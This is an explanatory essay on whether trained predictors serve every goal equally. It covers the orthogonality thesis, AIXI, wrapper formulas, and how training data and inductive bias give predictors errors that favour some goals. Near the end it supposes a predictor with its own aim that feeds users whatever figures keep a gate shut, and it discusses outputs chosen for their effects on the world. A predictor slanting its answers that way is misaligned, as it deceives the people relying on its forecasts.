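# Why trained predictors are not goal-neutral components

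## How a predictor and a goal are combined into an agent

In machine learning, a predictor is a system that assigns probabilities to what will happen or what someone will observe, and its training scores it on accuracy alone. An agent acts to achieve a goal. Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a good enough predictor needs only a short added program to become an agent. The program uses the predictor to estimate what each available action would lead to, then takes the action whose predicted result best fits the program's goal. If they are right, a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, since an engineer could replace the short program without changing the predictor. This argument assumes that the predictor works equally well for every goal, and there are several reasons to doubt that training produces such predictors.

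### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom named this conclusion the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He compares intelligence and final goals to perpendicular axes on a graph, because he thinks an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could possibly have almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In Bostrom's examples, an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, or calculating the digits of pi forever.

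Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Someone who thinks a fully rational being would see that counting sand is pointless can still accept the orthogonality thesis, as long as they agree that a sand-counter could be extremely good at getting sand counted. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as a very simple system that lacks the memory to hold a complicated goal, or a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He also restricts the thesis to logical possibility in a footnote, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent agent the goal of their choice, even if they knew how to build the intelligence.

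Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, conceding that the thesis "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient. Others are so large that they would cripple any agent, because the description would fill five planets or the agent would need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. Armstrong excludes both kinds. He also drops the suggestion that intelligence and goals vary freely, which sounds like a claim about how minds develop. He keeps a claim about which minds are possible, that high-intelligence agents "can exist" with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity. He makes a weaker claim about agents that people could actually build, that high intelligence puts very little constraint on what their final goals could be.

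A claim that something can exist needs only one example for each goal, so a recipe for making examples is an attractive argument here.

### An oracle and an agent

A programmer can easily change an AI's goal if the AI has an explicit utility function (a rule that scores every outcome) and separate machinery for raising the score. Armstrong points out that many designs, including neural networks, have no separate utility function to replace. His oracle argument avoids this problem by putting the goal in a different machine.

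An oracle here is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers human questions about the world, including questions about the likely consequences of a policy or decision. Armstrong imagines connecting an oracle to a human-level AI with some goal G. (He argues earlier in the paper that human-level AI, if it is possible at all, could have any goal a human has ever had, and many others.) The human-level AI asks the oracle what would result from each action it could take, then takes the action with the best result by the standard of G. Because the pair pursues G with a superhuman grasp of consequences, Armstrong counts it as a superintelligent agent with goal G. The argument doesn't depend on what G is, so the same oracle could be combined with an AI that has the opposite goal.

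Armstrong presents this as a problem for anyone who denies the thesis. Every superintelligence, whatever its goal, has to be able to predict what its actions would do. If superintelligence were compatible only with certain goals, an agent would lose this general skill when its goals changed to other ones, and it's hard to see why that would happen.

The argument passes a little quickly over where the options come from. An oracle helps only with options that somebody has thought to ask about, and a human-level AI thinks of human-level options, so the two together might choose very well, but only among ordinary plans. The obvious repair is to ask the oracle which plans are worth considering. Armstrong seems to have something like this in mind, since his closing list of what a denier must accept includes the impossibility of "general purpose planners" as well as of oracles. But a component that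 proposes plans does more than predict, and the more of the planning it does, the less obvious it is that the goal lies entirely outside it.

### The wrapper as a formula

Most of what the human-level AI does in Armstrong's argument is bookkeeping, and a short program could do it instead. The name for that program here is the wrapper: it holds the goal, queries the predictor about candidate actions, and picks the one that the predictions favour. For each action *a* it calculates an expected value:

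    EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o),   summed over all outcomes o

The predictor gives P(o | a), the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and the goal gives V(o), a number for how good that outcome is by the goal's standard. For each action, the wrapper multiplies the two for every outcome and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total.

Suppose a riverside meadow has a sluice gate, and a wrapper has to decide whether to open it. The predictor supplies four numbers.

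| Action | Probability that the meadow floods | Probability that it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Keep it shut | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose a predictor gives a meadow a 0.9 probability of flooding if a gate is opened and 0.2 if it stays shut. Two wrappers use these same predictions to choose the action with the higher expected value. The first is for a bird reserve that needs wet ground, so it gives a flooded meadow the value 1 and a dry one the value 0. Opening the gate scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and keeping it shut scores 0.2, so the wrapper opens the gate. The second is for a farmer who wants hay, so it gives a flooded meadow the value 0 and a dry one the value 1. Opening the gate now scores 0.1 and keeping it shut scores 0.8, so the wrapper keeps it shut. Because the farmer's value for each outcome is one minus the reserve's, the farmer's expected value for any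 action is also one minus the reserve's, and the two wrappers would rank any list of actions in opposite orders.

### AIXI, the idealised case

The formula covers a single choice. An agent that acts repeatedly in a world it doesn't yet understand also needs a way to get the probabilities and a way to plan several moves ahead. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Marcus Hutter (2000) combined decision theory, which gives the best action for someone who knows the true probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which gives a way to predict a sequence without knowing them. The resulting model, which researchers now call AIXI, is a predictor with a decision rule added.

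AIXI's predictor treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world. Simpler environments start with more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth as much. The predictor then uses Bayes' rule to revise the weights after each observation. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives the full action rule, which is the wrapper formula nested inside itself. AIXI picks the action that is best on average over what it might observe next, assuming that it will then pick the best action given that observation, and so on to the end of its lifetime. The total reward it expects along the way replaces V, with later rewards usually counting for less.

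Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal on average. No other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, averaged using those starting weights, though some agents do better in particular environments. AIXI is uncomputable, so we can only approximate it.

AIXI appeals to Armstrong because it works for whatever reward signal someone plugs in. His 2012 online draft, *General purpose intelligence*, said "utility function" instead, but a commenter objected that this was false, and Armstrong changed it to "reward signal" in the published paper. AIXI receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can maximise a reading, which is not quite the same as pursuing what the reading is supposed to measure. Its hypotheses also describe the world in incompatible vocabularies, so there is no fixed place in them to attach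 a goal about, say, meadows. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) closes part of this gap. It extends AIXI to any continuous utility function over the agent's history of actions and observations, and proves that a best policy exists for each. The goal is then no longer limited to an external reward, but it still concerns what the agent does and perceives, and involves the world behind the observations only indirectly.

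Armstrong uses a thought experiment to get from this impossible agent to possible ones. Suppose something like AIXI, with goal G, designs the most effective real-world AI for achieving G. That AI can exist, even though its designer can't. But this shows only that there is a best feasible agent for G, and we still have to assume that this agent is highly intelligent. The oracle argument is stronger on this point because it describes the mechanism.

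### How training makes a predictor

Real predictors are trained, usually starting from a neural network, which can be treated here as a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These are initially set at random. A language model is trained on text. The network takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then looks up which token came next and computes a loss, a penalty that grows as the probability the network gave that token shrinks. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.7 if the network gave the true token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred.

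Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each parameter, the training program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that helps, and repeats this with the next batch of text:

    new parameters = old parameters − step size × slope of the loss

Whatever a network learns about grammar, geography or what people do when a river floods, it learns because this helped it guess the next token at some point in training. Developers don't write any of it in. As an example of the scale involved, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens of curated web data and synthetic data (text that developers generate for the purpose).

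A network could in principle get a low loss by memorising its data, which would make it useless to a wrapper. So developers also measure the loss on held-out data, text kept out of training, to see how well the model generalises to unseen cases. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports the average loss of the company's own models on its internal code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that went on to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the geometric average of the probability given to the actual next token rose from about 37% to about 47%, which sounds modest for such a change in ability. However, held-out text is still similar to the training data, and a wrapper often needs predictions about actions that nobody has ever taken.

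Two kinds of trained predictor matter most at present. One is a language model that has finished pretraining, the first stage of training, but not the further training that turns it into an assistant. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 was at that point in October 2026. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), the company had pretrained the 2.8-trillion-parameter model for 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia processors and was still making later adjustments. To use such a model, a wrapper would describe an action in words and read off the continuations to which the model assigns high probability. These are forecasts of how a document would continue, and they forecast the world only to the extent that documents follow it.

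The other kind is the learned world model, which engineers train for robots and games. Given the current situation, perhaps a camera image or a game screen, and a possible action, it predicts what the robot or player would observe next. A planner can then try out long sequences of actions in the model before the robot moves. This is the closest thing in practice to P(o | a), and Genewein and colleagues count general agents built on world models among the very active areas of research. They also note that AIXI suggests the same approach for large pretrained models, with explicit planning and decision-making added on top of an increasingly universal predictor. They regard it as an open question whether today's agent software comes near that ideal, or whether models learn to make decisions internally during later training.

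In the wrapper formula, the goal enters only through V. The predictor supplies P, and the loss used to train it measures only whether the forecast matched the data, with no term for hay or wading birds. This describes how the predictor was scored, but the constructive argument also depends on a claim about the trained predictor itself, that nothing in it favours one goal over another.

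## What a predictor must be like to serve every goal equally

A goal-neutral predictor serves any goal in the wrapper equally well and adds no aim of its own. This definition combines three conditions: the predictor has no aim, its errors don't hurt some goals more than others, and nothing selected its outputs for their effects on the world. A predictor can fail any one of these and still meet the other two, but they are easy to treat as one condition because a predictor that fails one may well fail the rest.

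### Aims, errors and effects

A hydrologist who forecasts floods for the meadow may hope it floods because she loves wading birds. But if she makes each forecast by reading the river gauge and correctly copying the matching probability from a well-tested table, her figures are as useful to the hay farmer as to the bird reserve, and she would write down the same ones if nobody ever acted on them. A neural network would be in a similar position if it contained machinery directed at some objective that never affected its answers to the wrapper's questions.

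A predictor's errors can favour some goals over others without any aim behind them. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI weather models with a physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The AI models forecast records too rarely, so most of their error on extremes came from misses. The physics-based model forecast records more often, and most of its error came from false alarms. It tended to do better on scores that cover only the occasions when a record was broken, which ignore false alarms. The AI models generally did better on scores that count both kinds of error, one of which can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. A miss does more harm to a hospital that must call in staff for every heatwave, while a false alarm does more harm to a contractor who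 stops work at every warning, so the same forecasts could suit one and fail the other.

Suppose a bank's depositors will withdraw their money if a trusted forecast predicts a run on the bank, and leave it there if the forecast predicts calm. Either forecast would come true, so the two differ only in their effects. A regulator who prefers calm has both printed and releases the one that predicts it. The sheet of paper has no aim and the forecast is accurate, but the regulator chose it for its effect. An investor hoping to profit from a run also gets an accurate forecast, but it prevents the run.

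Training can do the regulator's job, which makes this failure hard to spot in a finished predictor. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, since it would be the same rock in a wider pipe. A thermostat on its own isn't one either, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with its designers counts as an agent, because they would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues treat most networks trained by reward in the same way. The frozen network wouldn't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different one. So to find out whether a predictor's outputs were chosen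 for their effects, we have to examine how developers trained and selected it, as well as what it does now.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call a predictor honest if its outputs depend on its data, its prior assumptions and the type of model, and not on how desirable the effects of an answer would be. An honest predictor can still be wrong because it had too little data or computing power, and their safety argument does not cover these mistakes. The definition also leaves open whether such mistakes affect all goals equally.

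### Failures in principle and in practice

A failure of neutrality is practical if it comes from finite data, limited computing power or imperfect training, and in-principle if it would remain without those limits. The difference matters because Armstrong's main claim is about which agents can exist, and a practical failure doesn't show that an agent is impossible.

In-principle and practical failures need different evidence. To establish an in-principle failure, we have to reason about an ideal predictor and show that it would fail too. An experiment on a real network can't show this alone, because a network trained on ten times the data might not fail. Practical failures need experiments, because we can learn little from a proof about the ideal predictor about how far a given network falls short of it. Bengio and colleagues separate two such shortfalls. A trained predictor may differ from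 the best probabilities that its data and prior assumptions support, which more computing power would help with. Those probabilities may also differ from the truth, which calls for more or better data.

More data alone wouldn't stop many of the weather models from underestimating extremes. Developers train them on squared error, which a model minimizes by predicting the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If there is a 10% chance that tomorrow reaches 41°C and a 90% chance that it reaches 31°C, the ideal output is 32°C, which gives no sign that the day could break a 40°C record. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of the average will underestimate events that researchers selected because they turned out extreme.

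This still looks like a practical failure, because the fault lies in the training target. A wrapper needs the probability of each outcome, and these models supply a single number. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared AI models that forecast a range of outcomes with a physics-based ensemble (a set of runs from slightly different starting conditions). Between 39% and 45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble. For the AI model WeatherNext 2 the figure was 9% to 17%, and it forecast roughly as many records as occurred. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI ensembles did better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, though their advantage on wind shrank at longer lead times and for records broken by wide margins. A different training target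 seems to have removed most of the slant against extreme heat.

### Why accuracy serves every goal

The case for neutrality rests on a short proof that measures error by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the only outcomes are flood and no flood, this distance is the difference between the two flood probabilities.

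Suppose that for every action the predicted distribution is within *e* of the true one, and that the goal gives every outcome a value between 0 and 1. The predictor has then put at most *e* of probability on the wrong outcomes. Even if all of it belongs on the worst outcome and sits on the best one, the expected value is off by at most *e*. Now let *a* be the action the wrapper chooses and *b* the action that is really best:

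    true EV(a) ≥ predicted EV(a) − e
               ≥ predicted EV(b) − e      (the wrapper preferred a)
               ≥ true EV(b) − 2e

The chosen action is therefore at most 2*e* worse than the best one, because the predictor may both overrate *a* and underrate *b* by up to *e*. If *e* is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02 for any goal, on a scale where the best and worst possible outcomes differ by 1.

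The proof holds for any goal. Armstrong's oracle is accurate by definition, so *e* is zero and his conclusion follows. The proof also holds if the predictor has an aim. The wrapper still loses at most 2*e* as long as the predictor's answers stay within *e* of the truth, although the aim might be a reason to doubt that they will.

Conversely, a predictor can serve every goal well only if it gets close to the true probabilities. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, show this for yes-or-no events by bounding how much the worst-served user could lose, across all goals with values in a limited range. That loss is at most twice the predictor's average error in probability, and at least the square of that error divided by 210. Getting close to the true probabilities can take an enormous amount of data. If all we know is that the probability varies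 smoothly with ten features of the situation, halving the error we can guarantee takes at least about 4,000 times as many examples. Gibbs and Tibshirani therefore aim for a weaker target, doing about as well as the best predictor in some restricted class. The results in *General agents contain world models* (2025) fit the same pattern, since the world model recovered from an agent's behaviour became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer-term goals.

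### What the bound assumes

Training aims for a low average loss, but the bound requires a small error on every action the wrapper queries. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows how much these can differ. Say it rains on half of all days. A cautious forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. A bold one always gives 0% or 100%, and is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry days. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The bold forecaster has the better score, 0.2 against 0.25.

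But suppose an agent must bet every day. A bet on rain wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet on dry weather wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. With the cautious forecasts, the agent bets on rain daily and gains an average of 0.4 a day, compared with 0.3 with the bold ones. An agent betting at even odds would do better with the bold forecasts, winning 80% of the time instead of half. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no single score of this type protects every agent. Calibration does offer some protection. If it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance, and likewise for every other figure, no agent with bounded stakes does appreciably worse than it would by using the overall frequency of rain every day.

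A wrapper's goal, unlike the bettor's, affects which situations the agent ends up in, and so which of the predictor's errors matter. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, prove a version of the bound for agents that act repeatedly, using a world model trained before anyone has set a task. The loss depends on the model's error in the situations that the chosen plan and the truly best plan would lead to. Both plans vary with the goal and may lead away from the training data, where errors are often larger, so a low average error on that data doesn't guarantee a small loss. They propose collecting data where the model is likely to be most wrong, because limiting the error there limits the loss for every goal.

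Small errors also add up over long plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for how large the resulting ranking mistakes can be. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and each one-step prediction is within 0.001 of the truth. For an agent that looks about 10 steps ahead, the model may rank two plans the wrong way round, but the real and predicted gaps in value between them can't both exceed 0.1 out of a possible 10. At 100 steps the limit is 10 out of a possible 100, up from 1% of the maximum to 10%. The rule is deliberately loose, and actual reversals may be much smaller. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) corrects the traditional formula for accumulated error, which could count more misplaced probability than the total available. These failures are practical ones, since a perfect model never reverses a ranking.

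The predictor must also treat actions as interventions. It must predict what would happen if the wrapper opened the gate, which may differ from what usually happens on days when the gate is open. The outcome also mustn't depend on the prediction. If a flood forecast prompts the neighbours to pile up sandbags, it changes the probability it was supposed to match.

The limit of 2*e* applies to values between 0 and 1. For other goals, we multiply it by the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes, so an agent for which this difference is large gets a much weaker guarantee in its own units.

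### An error that favours one goal

Suppose an agent must choose between two plans for a site beside a river. Plan A pays 10 and has a 10% risk of flooding, while plan B pays 9 and has a 2% risk. The predictor gets everything right except the flood risk of plan A, which it also puts at 2%. An agent that values only pay picks A, and is right to. Another agent values pay but also loses 50 if there is a flood:

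| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted worth to this agent | 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 9 | 9 − 0.02 × 50 = 8 |
| True worth to this agent | 10 − 0.10 × 50 = 5 | 9 − 0.02 × 50 = 8 |

The agent also picks A, which leaves it 3 worse off than B would have. This loss is well within the bound of about 8, which is 2 × 0.08 × 51, where 0.08 is the predictor's largest error and 51 is the range of the agent's outcomes, from −41 to 10. The bound limits the loss under any goal, but within that limit the loss may be large for one goal and zero for another.

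If a flood reduces an agent's utility by *c*, plan A is actually the better choice only when *c* is below 12.5. The predictor's mistake doesn't hurt agents below that threshold, but it lowers the expected utility of those above it by 0.08*c* − 1, so the predictor serves them worse the more they mind floods.

Calibration wouldn't fix this error. If plans like A and plans like B are equally common, a predictor that gives 6% for both is perfectly calibrated, and the agent still picks A, by 7 to 6. Giving floods more weight in the wrapper wouldn't fix it either. If the programmer raises the penalty from 50 to 5,000, the predicted worth of both plans falls by the same amount and A stays ahead by 1. The agent would therefore choose between these two plans as if only pay mattered.

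## How training data and inductive bias slant a predictor's guesses

Training tends to produce predictors with lopsided errors, such as one that misjudges the flood risk of one plan but gets everything else right. The training data cover some situations well and others hardly at all, and where data are missing, many different answers fit equally well.

### Rules that agree on the data

Suppose a predictor has to learn how y depends on x from three observations: y is 0 when x is 0, 1 when x is 1, and 2 when x is 2. The obvious rule is y = x. But y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) fits just as well, because the extra term is zero at all three points.

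| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

At x = 3 the rules give 3 and 9, and multiplying the extra term by a suitable constant gives any other value. The rules also disagree between the observations, giving 0.5 and 0.875 at x = 0.5. A fourth observation at x = 3 would settle that value, but x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is zero at all four points, so rules that fit all four can still disagree at x = 4, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

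More data of the same kind may not help. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes an object circling a fixed centre at a distance of 1. Under one law, the pull towards the centre weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does. Under the other, it grows in proportion to distance, like the pull of a spring. If the two pulls are equal at a distance of 1, both laws produce the same circle with the same timing, so a learner couldn't tell them apart even from an endless, perfect recording. Releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2 would distinguish them, because the inward acceleration is then 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. Yuan and Liu prove, for a broad class of possible laws, that a learner can recover the true one exactly when some permitted experiment separates every pair.

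So "unlimited data" has to mean data from every relevant kind of situation, because a predictor trained only on endless recordings of circular orbits could still be wrong about everything else.

### What breaks the tie

A learner has to give some answer at x = 3, so it must prefer some of the rules that fit the data over others. This preference is its inductive bias. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) connects this bias with the no-free-lunch theorem. Under that theorem, if any rule could have produced the data, no learning method does better than another on average. A method that extrapolates well does so because its bias happens to suit our world.

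Part of a network's bias comes from gradient descent. Suppose a tiny network predicts w₁a + w₂b from two inputs, *a* and *b*, and has one training example, in which *a* is 1, *b* is 2 and the right answer is 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit this example. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so if both weights start at zero, they end at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. If they start at 5 and 0, they already fit and don't change. On a new case in which *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the first network predicts 1 and the second predicts 5, even though they had the same data and the same loss.

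Architecture also affects what a predictor learns. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained networks on simulated planetary orbits, varied how many past positions each could use, and tested which physical quantities they could read from the networks' internal values. They scored each reading by R², the share of a quantity's variation that the reading accounts for. With two past positions, the network encoded the force of gravity almost perfectly, at an R² of about 0.999. With 100, it encoded force at only about 0.9, but it encoded the shape of the whole ellipse at about 0.998 and made better long-range forecasts. The 100-position network would therefore suit an astronomer who needs to point a telescope. An engineer trying to push an asteroid off course might well prefer the two-position network, since a pushed asteroid leaves its old ellipse, though Liu and colleagues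 only speculate that the force-based network would predict such cases better.

The order and frequency of the training data also affect a predictor's guesses. Imagine a predictor that stores one number, starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each observation. It ends at 5 if the observations are 0 and then 10, but at 2.5 if they are 10 and then 0. Frequency matters because training reduces the average loss. If one training example in a thousand concerns a flood, an error on floods adds a thousandth as much to the loss as an equal error on every example would, so a network with limited capacity lowers its loss only slightly by predicting floods correctly.

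Researchers often say that neural networks have a "simplicity bias", which would favour y = x in the table, but this description is fairly loose. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) treats it as an open problem how the bias changes when developers merely swap one common activation function (the simple curve that a network applies to its internal values) for another. There are principled ways to match a network's bias to its data in some toy settings, but developers mostly rely on trial and error.

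### Which goals the gaps affect

Suppose the truth is y = x, the predictor has learned the other rule, and a wrapper can set x to any whole number from 0 to 10. If the wrapper's goal is to make y equal 1, it sets x to 1 and succeeds. If its goal is to make y equal 9, it sets x to 3, where the predictor gives exactly 9, but the actual y is 3. The predictor works perfectly for the first goal and badly for the second, because pursuing the second leads to an x outside the training data.

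Economic models show a similar difference. DSGE models are systems of equations that economists use to simulate an economy. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026), networks trained on an economy's ordinary behaviour had errors of about 0.004 to 0.08 on a normalised scale. After a shock of five standard deviations, the sequence models' errors reached 3.3 to 3.8. A simple linear model had much smaller errors, so flexibility seems to have reduced accuracy where there were no data to constrain it. The experiment gave every model the same modest tuning, so it doesn't show the best that learned models can do. Still, these networks' predictions would be a good guide for a wrapper whose goal is steady growth in normal years, but not for one whose goal is to survive a crash.

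A situation can be unfamiliar only because it combines familiar elements in a new way. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) took world models trained on expert recordings of one task and tested them on eight variants with different goals. In one pair, the training task was to push a T-shaped block to a target, and the new task was to move around without touching the block. Each position and each movement in the new tasks was familiar, but many pairings of the two were rare. In the pushing recordings, for example, an agent far from the block is usually moving towards it.

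World models working from camera images often did worse on the new goals. To test whether vision was the cause, Nam and colleagues gave some predictors the true positions of all the objects. Planning with these predictors mostly remained successful in tasks that involved only free movement. In tasks that required touching or gripping something, planning got worse and prediction error often rose by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. Vision was therefore not the whole problem. Although the physics hadn't changed, the predictors still worked better for the goal behind their data than for several other goals.

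### Accurate orbits and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made their positions predictable before anyone knew why the orbits had that shape. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses, and it also applies to tides and falling apples. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits has learned a general law like Newton's or only a description of the orbits like Kepler's.

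Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further on a new task) to predict the force on a planet. Force is a simple function of the masses and the distance, so a network that already represented orbits in Newton's terms should have needed few examples.

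The network predicted forces in our solar system poorly when given 1% of the true forces as examples. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems and ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that reproduces the network's answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which does not include distance. A simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample, so the task was feasible.

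Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict moves almost always chose legal ones. But when a network was fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves. The network had apparently kept the information needed to predict moves and lost some of the rest. Such networks still learn something reusable. On the new task of judging which colour held more squares, a transformer trained on moves reached about 96% accuracy, against 75% for one trained from scratch.

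In a smaller test, three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, also made mostly poor force predictions. I wouldn't read much into this for current models, because the tested models weren't told that the numbers were forces and had only ten of them for each solar system.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the fine-tuning damaged what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of its internal values, to read off the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for the same kind of probe applied to the raw positions and 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, and after training on them the network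 encoded speed and distance less well.

A probe can mislead too, because it shows that a network contains information, not that the network uses it. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) found that even untrained networks with random parameters contained quantities that correlated with a pendulum's energy at up to 0.908. Trained networks learned an energy-like quantity that should stay constant, but it drifted during their forecasts. Correcting the drift improved 50-step predictions in every network trained on a pendulum without friction. The drift matters more to a wrapper than the probe score does, because the wrapper receives only the forecast.

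### The predictive-causal gap

A network with limited capacity also keeps only some of the information it receives. In *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, Kejun Liu (2026) studied simulated worlds made up of a "system" that the modeller cares about and an "environment" that affects it. Liu trained a small network to compress both into a single number whose next value would be easy to predict.

If the two parts are independent and the network can keep only one, the error left after its best forecast is the random noise in the part it keeps. The network therefore keeps the less noisy part, whether or not that part matters to anyone. For the meadow, it might keep the slow seasonal change in groundwater and drop the sudden storms, which would suit a farmer choosing a crop better than one deciding whether to move the cattle tonight.

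Liu trained 2,695 networks across 539 versions of this world and measured "causal fidelity", the share of the network's sensitivity that goes to the system. The average was 0.49, and only 2.5% of the networks exceeded 0.70. Liu concludes that training for prediction biases networks toward the environment and that extra capacity can't fix this. But 0.49 is almost an even split between the two variables. The main worked example is also weaker evidence than it appears. Its best compressed number gives the system slightly more weight than the environment, and it scores best mainly because it hardly varies, with a variance of about 0.07 against more than 2 for either part alone. A network can lower this kind of loss by choosing a quantity that barely changes. The extra capacity Liu considers is a more flexible way to compute the one number, whereas the obvious remedy is to let the network keep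 two.

In a second, more informative experiment, Liu trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, on an oscillator driven by a changing environment. When the loss covered both the oscillator and the environment, the environment dominated the network's memory in 55% of runs, compared with 24% when the loss covered only the oscillator. After the environment changed, the typical error rose by 82% for networks trained on both and stayed the same for those trained only on the oscillator. Developers decide what a predictor will be good at when they choose what the loss covers, before any wrapper has a goal.

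### Whether scale closes the gaps

One objection is that these are small networks trained on narrow data, and there is good evidence for it. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) found that training on a variety of Atari games made larger models reliably better across all of them, even with limited data. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes work by Kawata and colleagues in which a transformer learned a general method when its data was varied and a shortcut that failed elsewhere when its data was less varied, with a sharp switch between the two. Large language models are the most impressive case, since the OpenAI model that produced new mathematics can't have copied it from its data, though it had further training after pretraining.

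Scale alone has worked less well for physics. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) points to video models that break physical laws despite very large training sets, and to errors on unfamiliar scenes that depend more on how the scenes look than on how the objects move. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the orbit network's trouble to how its input positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network wasn't told which bins were neighbours. In a simpler test with the same number of bins, adding data helped less and less, but reducing the number to 128 improved the results dramatically.

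The newest orbit results also favour added structure. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a planet's next position along with its angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Across five training runs, adding angular momentum cut the average squared error in position from 0.86 to 0.14, even though the network did not use its angular-momentum output when forecasting. They also fine-tuned networks to predict the direction of the force, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A plain network scored 0.337, while one that used positions relative to the star and had extra training on how its internal values should change over time scored 0.544. This is a clear gain, but it comes from a single pretraining run and the score is still far from perfect.

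Without a helpful bias, what anyone can learn from data is also limited. Yuan and Liu show that physical laws, like the probabilities in Gibbs and Tibshirani's proof, can take an enormous amount of data to learn if all we know is that they vary smoothly. Real laws are usually much simpler than that worst case, and a bias towards simple rules lets a learner take advantage of this. Removing inductive bias would therefore make a predictor neutral only in the trivial sense that it would be useless for every goal.

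### A slant without an aim

None of these experiments found errors that pushed towards a particular outcome. The orbit network's mistaken formulas changed from sample to sample and didn't favour any arrangement of planets. If a predictor had the goal of keeping the meadow dry, we would expect it to exaggerate how much a closed gate benefits the bird reserve and to give the farmer whatever figures kept the gate shut.

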